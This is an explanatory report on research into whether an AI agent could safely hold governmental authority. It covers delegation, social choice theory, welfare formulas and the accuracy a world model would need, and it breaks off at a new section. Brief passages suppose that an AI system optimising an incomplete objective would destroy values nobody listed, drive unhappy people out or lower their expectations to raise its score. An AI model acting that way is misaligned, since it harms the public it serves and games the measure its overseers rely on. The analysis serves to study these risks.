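# Giving AI systems governmental authority: what a safety guarantee would require

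## What it means to give an AI system public authority

Public authority is the power to make decisions that bind everyone in a community, whether or not they agree. A parliament exercises it when it sets an income tax, and so does a city when it sets how long a traffic light stays red. AI systems have so far mostly assisted the people who hold this power, though Albania's prime minister gave a chatbot the title of minister for public procurement in September 2025. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024), a paper from ETH Zürich, examines what would have to be true before a system could safely hold the power itself. It gives a mathematical definition of a governing system that serves the public, and proves that under certain assumptions a system can come close to meeting it.

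The decisions at issue are binding collective decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Democracy* describes collective decisions as ones that people make for a group and that are "meant to be binding on all the members". In its discussion of political authority, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a duty to obey from a duty not to interfere. Foreign states owe a legitimate government non-interference, but only those under its authority have to follow its specific directives. A patient may ignore a doctor's recommendation, but a taxpayer may not ignore the tax rate just because he would have chosen another one. Delegation here means giving an agent the power to make binding decisions, as opposed to asking it for advice that a person can reject.

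### Five degrees of involvement

An AI system can take part in binding decisions by giving advice, applying a fixed rule automatically, using discretion in individual cases, making rules, or governing in general.

Advising officials looks like the safest role for an AI system. The legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, distinguish supportive uses of machine learning, which inform an official's own judgment, from determinative uses, which decide the outcome. They consider supportive uses unremarkable, at least under American administrative law. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for deciding how much autonomy an organisation should allow its AI agents, cautions that flawed advice can still degrade the human decision. A human signature also does not prove that a system only advises. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level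 Bureaucracies*, describe how the Dutch student-grants office brought in computers from the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s its officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed.

The same office then began applying a fixed rule automatically. A 1986 statute set out the assessment in great detail. The computer decided and printed the result, and a person looked at the file only if the student objected. The Netherlands automated speeding fines in a similar way in 1990. A camera photographs the number plate, and a central agency's computers issue a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. Under the old system, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing.

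One benefit of this is that a computer program will not reason like the head of the old grants department, who once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. But Bovens and Zouridis also found that discretion had moved to the system designers, who had to decide what a vague term in the statute meant before they could program it. An administrative court rejected the designers' reading of the rules on travel expenses. It could do so because it had a statute to compare the program with.

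When an AI system has discretion over individual cases, nobody has written down the formula for its decisions beforehand. Coglianese and Lehr imagine a pipeline regulator whose machine-learning system forecasts failures from hundreds of variables and orders a section of pipe to be shut, with no human involved. The forecast may be excellent, but it cannot provide the kind of causal explanation governments traditionally give for their actions.

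Rule-making goes further, because an algorithm could "choose from among many possible rules the one that an agency embeds in law", as The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* puts it. Coglianese and Lehr give the traffic lights of Los Angeles as a small existing example. The colour of the light is the rule for drivers, but an algorithm sets it, and no official can really explain its timing. They doubt that algorithms alone could make weightier rules, since these require normative judgments as well as predictions.

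Berdoz and Wattenhofer consider giving an AI system the authority of a general government. It would set the tax rates and public spending that a parliament now sets, and its aim would be the welfare of the whole society.

Safety becomes hard to guarantee when a system makes rules. When it only applies them, a court or a superior can check its output against a statute it did not write. A faulty program may repeat one error ten thousand times, which an unjust official could not, but someone can still identify each error by consulting the statute. A system that makes rules writes part of the standard itself, and a bad rule affects everyone at once. In general government, there is little to judge a decision against except how society fares afterwards. American constitutional law reflects a similar concern about delegating rule-making. According to *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*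 (Caputo, 2025), Congress may hand rule-making to an agency only with an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be extremely explicit when the question is a major one.

These degrees differ from the autonomy levels common in writing on AI agents. For example, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. That scale measures how closely a person is involved, whereas the degrees above measure what the system's decision settles for other people. A traffic-light controller can do little harm even when people only observe it, while a system that drafts a country's tax law may do a great deal of harm if the person approving the drafts has stopped reading them.

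### Why delegation is a problem even among humans

Delegating a decision creates what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which the principal delegates and the agent decides. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives citizens and their elected representatives as one example, and shareholders and managers as another. The problem arises from two kinds of ignorance. Before the appointment, the principal cannot fully assess what the agent is like, including its motives, which economists call adverse selection. After the appointment, the principal cannot see everything the agent does, which they call moral hazard.

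Different goals alone do not produce the problem, because if both sides had the same information, the principal could in theory write a contract that made loyal service the agent's best option. But contracts need enforcing, and *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) points out that the usual remedies assume an independent third party, such as a court, that can verify the facts afterwards.

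Democracies have built up several remedies for human officials, all backed by the possibility of dismissal. Elections let voters judge candidates by their past and remove them later, which gives rulers a reason to respond to what people need. The best-known evidence for this is the economist Amartya Sen's observation that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to that incentive. For administrative decisions, Bovens and Zouridis list countersignature by a superior, legal review before a decision goes out, objection procedures and appeal to an administrative court. Courts often lack the expertise to judge whether a technical decision was right, so, as Caputo explains, they check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons rather than a justification invented afterwards.

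It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI systems. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) finds both hidden information and hidden action when people delegate work to AI agents. Disclosure duties are a standard remedy for hidden information, but nobody can yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports it accurately, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls an open scientific question. The threat of dismissal or electoral defeat works on people who want to keep their office, and there is no obvious reason why a trained system should respond to it in the same way. Caputo is more hopeful about learning the reasons for a system's decisions. He suggests that interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, and monitoring of the model's written reasoning could one day reveal more about why a system decided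 as it did than anyone can learn about a human official, though this is not yet an established method.

In a caption to a drawing comparing a democratic and an autonomous government, Berdoz and Wattenhofer write that "transparent elections must be replaced with reliable alignment mechanisms." Alignment here means that the system always takes the actions that best serve the public's welfare over time. The proposal follows from a simple view of what governments are for. In the slides for their talk, Berdoz and Wattenhofer reduce the task of government "in theory" to predicting the effects of each course of action and selecting the one that maximises social welfare. If that is all government does, elections are just one possible way to get the selection right.

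The scheme would keep a form of voting. The system needs people to report how satisfied they would be with various states of society, and the paper likens these reports to ballots. But the scheme includes no vote to remove the ruler. The guarantee of alignment would have to replace the threat of dismissal as the check on the ruler, so much depends on how good the guarantee is.

### Test results and guarantees

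As far as Berdoz and Wattenhofer know, every existing measure of alignment is a posteriori, or based on evidence after the fact. Developers count a system as aligned as long as it shows no misbehaviour, for example under red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Berdoz and Wattenhofer think this is inadequate for government and want an a priori guarantee, meaning a proof, before the system takes office, that its decisions will serve the public if stated assumptions hold.

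Their main reason is that AI systems are brittle. A system may do well in every situation its testers thought of but fail in one they missed, and the harm from a single bad decision about a whole society could outweigh the benefits of all the good ones. Governments also cannot test each action repeatedly, as a laboratory could.

Even decades of safe operation prove little about an AI system's future risk. Suppose a system has set a country's taxes for thirty years without a disaster, and suppose the risk is the same each year and independent of earlier years. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that record is still compatible with a yearly risk of disaster of about 9.5 per cent. Showing that the yearly risk is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. Testers can simulate years much faster, but a simulated society is a model, and its errors affect the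 test results.

A proof has a different weakness. It moves the doubt from the system's behaviour to the assumptions, and if one of them is false, the proof gives no protection. Berdoz and Wattenhofer name two prerequisites. Someone must define alignment as a measurable quantity, and someone must understand reasonably well, independently of the system, how its available actions affect society. They prove that if predictions of these effects are accurate enough, a near-optimal way of governing exists and a computer can calculate it. The advantage over testing is that critics can examine the assumptions before anyone has to obey the system.

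Berdoz and Wattenhofer write that a society would not trust a human policymaker with hidden motives and an unknown track record. That seems right, but the comparison supports their argument less than it appears to. A track record is evidence after the fact, and voters accept it from politicians in place of proof because they can vote them out. The case for demanding proof is therefore strongest where a decision does irreversible damage or where nobody can take the authority back in time. If a legislature could undo a bad choice within months, a long trial period might reasonably count for more than Berdoz and Wattenhofer allow.

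### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

Any such proof needs a description of governing that is simple enough to calculate with. For example, an AI agent might pick one of ten tax schedules each year for a country of ten million people. The agent has few options, but its only instruction is to serve the general welfare, so this is general government on a small scale.

The state is a full description of the society at one moment, including the circumstances of all ten million people and everything else that matters, such as prices, public debt and the condition of the hospitals. The actions are the ten schedules. Berdoz and Wattenhofer allow infinitely many states but only finitely many actions, since people can choose which decisions to delegate.

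A decision rule specifies which schedule to pick in each possible state. (The technical literature calls this a "policy", but this report keeps that word for public policy.) A simple rule might be to pick the schedule with the highest top rate whenever debt exceeds a certain level, and the one with the lowest top rate otherwise. A decision rule is more than a plan because it covers whatever state the country turns out to be in.

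To compare decision rules, the agent needs a world model, which gives the probability of every possible next state for each present state and action. If unemployment is 6 per cent and the agent picks the third schedule, the model might give a 30 per cent chance that unemployment will be above 7 per cent next year. The probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so the description of the present state must include anything from the country's past that still matters. Mathematicians call a problem with this structure a Markov decision process. The number of possible sequences of schedules grows quickly, reaching ten billion over ten years, and the economy might respond to each sequence in different ways.

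The last component is the discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number below 1 that sets how much next year's welfare counts relative to this year's. Berdoz and Wattenhofer include it to reflect people's preference for having benefits sooner. With γ at 0.95, welfare ten years ahead counts about 60 per cent as much as welfare today, and welfare fifty years ahead about 8 per cent as much.

The choice of γ can change which schedule an aligned agent picks. Suppose one schedule is a generous tax cut that raises the country's welfare to 0.8 this year, on a scale from 0 to 1, but weakens the public finances so much that welfare is 0.5 in every later year. A more cautious schedule gives 0.6 every year. At a γ of 0.95, the discounted totals are 10.3 for the tax cut and 12 for the cautious schedule, so the agent picks the cautious one. If γ is below two thirds, the same agent with the same world model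 picks the tax cut.

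## Turning the public's interest into a number

In the tax example, a single number such as 0.8 or 0.6 stood for a whole country's welfare in a given year. An AI agent needs such a number to compare tax schedules, but nobody can measure it directly. Berdoz and Wattenhofer first turn each person's preferences into satisfaction levels, then combine everyone's levels with a social welfare function, a formula that gives one number for the whole society. Economists have studied both steps since the mid-twentieth century. They know fairly exactly which formulas are possible, but there are several, and they favour different people.

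### From preferences to satisfaction levels

A person can prefer low taxes and crowded hospitals to high taxes and short waiting lists without attaching a number to either. The economist Gérard Debreu proved that if her preferences meet three conditions, a utility function can represent them, giving every state of society a number, with higher numbers for the states she prefers. Her preferences must be complete, so that for any two states she either prefers one or is indifferent. They must be transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. And they must be continuous, which means roughly that a tiny change in a state never reverses a clear preference.

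Continuity rules out some consistent preferences. Suppose someone would not give up even a little civil liberty for any income, and considers income only when two states are equal in liberty. If liberty and income can both vary by any amount, no utility function represents her preferences.

Debreu's numbers also show only the order in which someone ranks the states. If 1, 2 and 3 represent a person's ranking of three states, so do 1, 2 and 100. Berdoz and Wattenhofer have everyone report within the same fixed limits, but two people who both answer 7 may not be equally satisfied. They point out that the shared limits alone do not make the answers comparable.

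### Arrow's theorem and the way around it

To combine many people's satisfaction levels, Berdoz and Wattenhofer adopt the usual conditions of social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. The method must rank the possible states of society whatever levels people report (unrestricted domain). Its ranking of two states must depend only on people's levels in those two states (independence of irrelevant alternatives). If everyone is more satisfied in one state than in another, the method must rank that state higher (weak Pareto). Finally, the ranking must not depend on which person has which level (anonymity).

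No method that uses only each person's ranking of the options can meet all these conditions, even though they look harmless. Under majority voting, for example, the group's preferences can run in a circle. Suppose Ana ranks a low tax first, then a medium one, then a high one. Ben's order is medium, high, low, and Carla's is high, low, medium. One majority prefers low to medium, another prefers medium to high, and a third prefers high to low.

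Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting methods have this kind of problem too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, with three or more options no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking while also satisfying weak Pareto, independence and the absence of a dictator. A dictator is one person whose strict preferences always prevail. Berdoz and Wattenhofer require anonymity, which is a stronger condition than the absence of a dictator, so the theorem applies to their conditions too.

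Amartya Sen responded by giving the rule more information. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains why knowing how strongly each person feels is not enough. Learning that one step up in tax matters twice as much to Ana as the next step requires looking at three states, and independence lets the rule consider only two at a time. So the rule needs comparisons between people. The informational basis is the assumption about which comparisons are meaningful.

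The same three people could live in either of two states of society. Their satisfaction levels are 9, 9 and 1 in the unequal state, with Carla at the bottom, and 5 each in the equal state. The unequal state is better if we compare the sums, 19 to 15, but the equal state is better if we compare the levels of the worst-off person, 5 to 1.

Suppose first that we can compare differences between people but not levels. We can then tell that Ana would lose as much as Carla would gain from a move to the equal state, but not which of them is worse off in the unequal one. We could therefore just as well add ten points to Carla's levels, making them 11 and 15 instead of 1 and 5. The totals become 29 and 25, so the sum is still 4 points higher in the unequal state. But the lowest levels are now 9 and 5, so the worst-off rule selects the unequal state instead of the equal one. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved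 in 1977 that, given the other conditions, the sum is the only anonymous rule when differences are comparable but levels are not.

If levels are comparable but differences are not, we may relabel the levels in any way that keeps their order, for example by changing every 5 to an 8. The equal state still has the higher minimum, but its total rises to 24, so this time the ranking by sum changes. The rules that remain rank states by the level of the person in a certain position, such as the bottom.

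### One formula and its exponent

Berdoz and Wattenhofer gather the permitted rules into a single formula, the power mean. For N people with satisfaction levels u₁ to u_N, it is

W_q = ((u₁^q + u₂^q + … + u_N^q) / N)^(1/q)

At q = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which ranks states in the same order as the sum if the population is fixed. At q = 0 the formula is undefined, so its limit is used instead, which is the geometric mean (the N-th root of the product of all the levels). A lower q gives more weight to people who are badly off. As q falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest level in society, and as q rises towards plus infinity, it approaches the highest.

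The equal state scores 5 at every q. The unequal state scores 6.3 at q = 1, 4.3 at q = 0 and 2.5 at q = −1, and its score approaches 1 as q goes to minus infinity. The two states tie when q is about 0.29. An agent using a higher q would choose the unequal state, and one using a lower q would choose the equal state, even if both had identical data about Ana, Ben and Carla.

The informational basis limits the choice of q, as a table by Berdoz and Wattenhofer shows:

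| Informational basis | A statement that has meaning | Permitted q |
|---|---|---|
| No comparisons between people | "Ana prefers the first state" | none (Arrow's theorem) |
| Levels comparable | "Ana is better off than Carla" | −∞ or +∞ |
| Differences comparable | "Carla gains more than Ana loses" | 1 |
| Levels and differences comparable | both of the above | −∞, 1 or +∞ |
| Ratios comparable | "Ana is twice as satisfied as Carla" | any |

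Only the last row allows the geometric mean, and its requirements are hard to meet. Ratios require a true zero, a level at which a person has no satisfaction at all. A survey scale from 1 to 10 has none, because its designers could just as well have numbered it from 11 to 20. On the 11-to-20 scale, the unequal state is 19, 19 and 11, and the equal state is 15 for everyone. The geometric means are 15.8 and 15, so the unequal state now ranks higher only because the numbering changed.

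The theorems behind the table are also more complicated than the table suggests. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, show that when only levels are comparable, anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity allow a society to rank states by the satisfaction of the member at any fixed position between worst-off and best-off. That position could be the median, which no power mean picks out. Roberts notes that when levels and differences are both comparable, the options narrow to the worst-off, the best-off and the total only with a further condition, separability, which requires that people who are equally satisfied in two states not affect how the two rank. Berdoz and Wattenhofer refer to "small technical assumptions" here, but separability is also a moral position, because under it, how the winners and losers stand relative to everyone else is irrelevant.

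Roberts also shows that few ways of combining people's welfare levels into one number remain if the scale has no true zero. Suppose a society of two people regards the levels (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. It must then regard (10, 10) and (6, 18) as equally good, because the second comparison is the first with every level doubled and then reduced by 10, which only changes the scale. Such a society cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows.

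### Who chooses the exponent

Berdoz and Wattenhofer treat the informational basis as a philosophical question outside the scope of their paper. Even if philosophers settled it in favour of ratios, any exponent would still be allowed, and someone would have to choose one. That choice is political, even if it is written as a number in a program, because it decides how much total satisfaction to give up so that the worst-off have more, and political parties have always fought over that.

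Expressing an attitude to inequality as an exponent, q, would let citizens see it and argue about it, whereas they have to infer a minister's attitude. But the same q would govern every decision delegated to the system, so the system could not be strictly egalitarian about access to hospitals and more relaxed about business subsidies, as a legislature can. Designers might also choose q for technical convenience, because the near-optimal guarantee does not cover the two infinite exponents, and the number of people the system must ask can become very large away from q = 1.

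One could put q to a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Arrow's theorem does not rule out majority voting. If the options lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite, majority preferences cannot run in a circle, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The possible values of q, an exponent, lie on a line, so this might work, at least if people judge q as a principle rather than by which value would lower their own taxes. But the entry's example of such a line is the tax rate. If voters rank tax rates this way, majority voting on the rate already gives a consistent answer without comparing people's satisfaction. The formula is more useful for decisions with many dimensions, such as a national budget.

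People may disagree about the comparisons as well as the exponent. Ana may think Carla is worse off than Ben, while Ben thinks the opposite. *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Roberts 1996) examines how to merge such views. If the comparisons include ratios, a rule that multiplies them together can merge them. If they include only levels and differences, the only rule that satisfies the paper's mild conditions adopts one person's comparisons and ignores everyone else's. That person is a dictator like the one in Arrow's theorem, but at the earlier stage of judging how well off everyone is.

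### Honest reports

The formula uses what people report, and they may have reasons to misreport. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule always picks one winner, at least three options can win, and voters may hold any ranking, then someone can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking, unless one voter always decides the winner.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with the Borda count, in which each voter gives four points to her first choice among four options, three to her second and so on. Among fifteen voters, option z beats option x 52 points to 51. One voter's true order is y, x, z, w. If she instead ranks x first and z last, x beats z 52 to 51, an outcome she prefers.

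Satisfaction reports are even easier to manipulate. In the example with levels 9, 9 and 1, Carla prefers the equal state, which loses by 19 to 15 under the sum. If she reports a 10 for it instead of a 5, it wins by 20 to 19. Ana and Ben can respond by reporting a 10 for the unequal state and a 1 for the equal one, which makes the totals 21 and 12. Once everyone uses only the two ends of the scale, the sum only counts how many people favour each state and loses the information about strength of feeling, which was the way around Arrow's theorem. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list honest reporting among the properties a method might have, but they do not require it.

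Some theorists think the problem of strategic voting is overrated, because strategic voters need to know how others will vote, and under some voting rules even a computer would struggle to find the best false ballot. People can exaggerate on a satisfaction scale without that knowledge or calculation. Dowding and van Hees, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, defend the Ralph Nader supporters who voted for Al Gore in 2000, because these voters sincerely preferred Gore to George W. Bush. This is a fair defence of a ballot, which expresses a choice, but a satisfaction report is used as a measurement, so a false one distorts the figure that the agent maximises.

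### Fixed people, fixed tastes and whole societies

Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that the population and its tastes never change, because otherwise it is unclear what serving the public's future interests would mean. Real governments affect who is born, who immigrates and who leaves. If Carla emigrates from the unequal society, its average satisfaction rises from 6.3 to 9, although neither Ana nor Ben is better off. A system that maximised the average over a changing population would have a reason to drive unhappy people out.

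Using the total instead leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can count as better than a smaller one that flourishes. One remedy is to count only satisfaction above a critical level. This requires still more information, because even ratio comparisons allow only a critical level of zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains.

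A government runs schools and pays for public broadcasting, so it could also raise satisfaction by teaching people to expect less. The model excludes this by assuming that each person's utility function is constant, but that assumption would not constrain a deployed system. Berdoz and Wattenhofer admit that the assumption is open to challenge and that they do not know how to include changing preferences in their analysis. Earlier work by David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia let preferences change, but in their model the state of society consists only of the current preferences.

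The scheme also requires a sample of citizens to rate the world model's possible futures for an entire society. Even a citizen who knows her own street well has little basis for giving the whole country a precise score. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge this too, and suggest that later work could allow for people who see only part of society's state.

One benefit of asking people about outcomes rather than plans is that their mistaken predictions don't affect the result. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, and the weak Pareto condition would then recommend the duel. If they instead rate the possible outcomes and the world model supplies the probabilities, the recommendation depends on the model's accuracy rather than on their own estimates of who would win.

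### Rights

Blackorby and Bossert call such formulas welfarist, meaning that they use only information about well-being. Liberty and autonomy matter only as far as they contribute to well-being. If Carla's satisfaction is 1 because the state imprisoned her without trial, the formula gives the same result as if a disease had lowered it to 1.

The main argument for welfarism is that a change is pointless if it makes nobody better off. But Sen showed in 1970 that weak Pareto, a much weaker condition than welfarism, can conflict with individual rights. In his example, two men called Lewd and Prude have a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, next best to read it himself, and least of all for nobody to read it.

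Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book. Lewd's right puts Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and Prude's right puts nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so weak Pareto puts Prude's reading above Lewd's. These three rankings form a cycle, and Sen proved that no rule for combining preferences can avoid such conflicts in every case.

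One response is to ignore meddlesome preferences, such as Prude's wish about what Lewd reads, but someone must then decide which preferences are meddlesome. Other critics reject Sen's definition of a right as the power to settle part of the social ranking, and would treat a right as a limit on what others may do. This definition suits Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model better, because people in that model choose which actions to delegate. A constitution could leave imprisonment without trial off the list of delegated actions. Rights would be harder to protect when a permitted action violates them as a side effect, for example when a change in court funding delays trials by several years. Whether good results could justify government by AI at all is a separate question.

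### What happens to the things nobody mentioned

A formula can also fail by leaving out something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a system whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another.

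If the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If an unmentioned attribute were still above that level, the system could raise its score by trading some of it for a little more of a mentioned one, so it would not have settled yet. The system destroys things because it can use them as resources elsewhere, not out of hostility.

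Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with 5 of each. A system whose objective contains only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, value rises at first and falls later, so someone who reviewed the system early would have judged it a success. Optimizing any other pair also eventually leads to a loss.

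Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective can push overall value to people below any given level, provided the missing attribute can fall far enough. The central condition is that no attribute can go to an extreme while overall value stays above a given level. The result does not hold where a huge gain in one attribute can always make up for the loss of another.

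Berdoz and Wattenhofer partly avoid this problem because their objective contains no list of attributes. Citizens rate whole states, so anything they care about can influence the rating. But they can rate only what they know about. If the description of a future state omits the condition of the groundwater, or nobody reads that part, groundwater is in effect an unmentioned attribute. The same applies to the interests of people who are not asked, such as small children.

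In one remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine, a person revises the objective at regular intervals after seeing what the system has done to the world. In theory, this produces value even if the system behaves as badly as its current objective allows. A society would therefore do better to keep the right to change what the system maximises than to set the formula permanently. This requires institutions that can notice a neglected value before it reaches its minimum.

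### Collecting millions of opinions

People can describe what they value in their own words, and a language model can synthesize what they write. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts this approach with opinion polls, which since the 1930s have collected constrained answers to constrained questions.

Fish, Gölz and Parkes (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, combine this ability with voting theory. They prove that a procedure will select a proportionally representative list of statements if it receives perfect answers to certain queries. Roughly, if a fifth of the participants share a view, they are entitled to a fifth of the statements. They then test how well a language model's answers can substitute for perfect ones. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), identifies the two tasks involved as writing new statements that people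 could agree on and predicting what each participant would think of them. Like Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee, the proof holds only as far as the predictions are accurate.

Fish and colleagues applied the procedure to a survey on abortion policy and summarised the opinions in five statements. In a trial with 100 representative US residents, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. That is a strong result on a divisive subject, though with 100 people the true share could be from about 76 to 90 per cent. The result would be weaker if the other 16 shared an outlook, because the procedure would then have missed a minority.

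The largest experiment involved an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested it with small British groups that discussed Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage, climate change and universal childcare. Participants wrote down their opinions, the machine drafted a statement for the whole group to endorse, and it revised the draft after they criticised it. Tessler and colleagues used several rounds of human responses to train the machine to write statements that would win as much approval from the group as possible.

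Tessler and colleagues report that the study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The statements also gave prominence to dissenting views. These are good results for a mediator, but they do not show that the machine measures the public's interest. People can approve of a statement because it is vague, and someone who approves of a statement about immigration may still be dissatisfied with an immigration law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that researchers have done relatively little empirical work on how well language models perform such tasks. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

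The experiment also bears on the assumption of fixed tastes, because participants often changed their views after the discussion and moved towards a shared position. If a few rounds of mediated debate can do that, a government that consults its citizens through such a machine will alter the preferences it sets out to record. This may be welcome in a democracy, where people are supposed to learn from one another, but it is a problem for a proof in which every utility function is constant.

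Other researchers want to spare citizens the work of answering by training a language model to answer for each of them. Jarrett, Pîslar and Bakker (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a good representative as one whose participation leads to the same collective outcome as the person's own would have. They fine-tuned language models to represent people in a search for consensus and concluded that the approach is feasible. Their standard is sensible because an error that doesn't change the outcome does no harm. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies how well personalised "digital twins" of citizens predict their preferences. It also raises the concern that when the twins interact, the information that enters the system can affect both the twins and the collective result.

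The power mean requires a satisfaction level for each person in each possible state, on a scale that allows comparisons, and none of these methods yet supplies one. If digital representatives did, the harm from their errors would depend on q. Suppose Carla's representative reports her satisfaction in the unequal state as 2 when it is really 1. Under the sum, the error doesn't change the ranking, because the unequal state was already ahead. Under the geometric mean, the unequal state's score rises from 4.3 to 5.5 and overtakes the equal state's. The formulas that protect the worst-off are therefore the most sensitive to mistakes about them, and a language model may well have the least data about these people.

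## The proof that a near-optimal governing rule exists

Once a society has a formula for its welfare, governing it well becomes a planning problem. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that an AI agent can solve this problem almost optimally if it has specified amounts of predictive accuracy, computing and public consultation. For the country of ten million people and ten tax schedules, no government could supply these amounts. The proof is still useful because it shows where the difficulty comes from and which part of it better algorithms might remove.

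### Society as a decision process

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a designer attaches a reward to each action. Berdoz and Wattenhofer base the reward on people's satisfaction instead and call the result a social Markov decision process. The states, actions, probabilities and discount factor stay the same. The reward for an action is the expected welfare of the next state. If the third tax schedule is equally likely to lead to a society with welfare 0.4 or 0.8, its reward is 0.6.

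A decision rule's score is its expected discounted welfare:

W = E[w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …]

Here w₁ is the power mean of everyone's satisfaction after the first decision, w₂ is the same mean after the second, and so on. E is the average over all chance outcomes. If yearly welfare always lies between 0 and 1, W lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The width of this range is ΔW. An aligned agent always takes actions that maximise W.

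A short proof shows that W is the "value function" of an ordinary Markov decision process. The many theorems that planning researchers have already proved about value functions therefore apply to W.

An agent with an imperfect world model will sometimes miss the best action, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer also define a weaker target. A decision rule has the near-optimal guarantee if, from any given state, its W is within ε of the best achievable W with probability at least 1−δ. They call such a rule "probably approximately aligned", after the "probably approximately correct" standard in machine learning theory.

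A rule can count as near-optimal and still do considerable harm. Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is a tenth of ΔW, so ε is 1. The country would lose this much if its welfare were 0.1 lower every year forever, or if welfare fell from 1 to 0 for the first year and then recovered completely. In the earlier example, with γ at 0.95, the discounted totals were 10.3 for the tax cut and 12 for the cautious schedule. ΔW is 20 in that case, and a tenth of it is 2, which is more than the 1.7 difference between the totals. If the cautious schedule is the best option, an agent that chose the tax cut every time would still satisfy the guarantee.

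The other tolerance, δ, covers only the risk that the agent draws an unrepresentative sample of possible futures and citizens, not a badly chosen welfare formula or dishonest reports. The guarantee also compares the rule only with what the delegated actions can achieve, so if all ten tax schedules would ruin the country, a near-optimal rule may ruin it too.

### How accurate the world model must be

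The main result, Theorem 2, has one demanding condition. For every state and every action, the KL divergence between the true probabilities p and the model's probabilities p̂ must satisfy

KL(p, p̂) < ε²(1−γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

If the condition holds, a rule with the near-optimal guarantee exists, and an agent can compute it.

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of p/p̂ over the possible next states, weighted by their true probabilities. It is zero if the model is exactly right and grows as the model's probabilities move further from the true ones. If γ is 0.9 and ε is a tenth of ΔW, the divergence must be below 0.01 × 0.0001 / 8, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷.

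Suppose the only uncertainty about next year is whether a trade agreement will pass, and the true chance is 50 per cent. The model's estimate may then be off by at most about 0.025 percentage points. If γ is 0.95, the limit on the divergence falls to 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ and the permitted error to about 0.006 percentage points. A patient society therefore needs a much more accurate model than an impatient one, because errors accumulate for longer before discounting makes them unimportant.

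For rare events, the permitted error is even smaller in absolute terms. If the true yearly risk of a banking crisis is 0.1 per cent and γ = 0.9, the model's estimate must be between about 0.098 and 0.102 per cent. If the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite, and the theorem offers no guarantee however accurate the rest of the model is.

These figures assume a single uncertain event, but the divergence covers the whole state of society, and the divergences of independent events add up. If next year depends on a hundred independent fifty-fifty events and the model is equally wrong about each, the permitted error falls to 0.0025 percentage points per event. With one such event for each of the ten million citizens, it falls below a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. A coarser description of society would contain fewer events for the model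 to get wrong, but it would still have to include everything that affects people's satisfaction or the country's future.

The limit also applies to states the country has never been in, such as hyperinflation or civil war, and to actions nobody has tried there. Whether anyone could build such a model is a separate question.

### Planning with imagined futures

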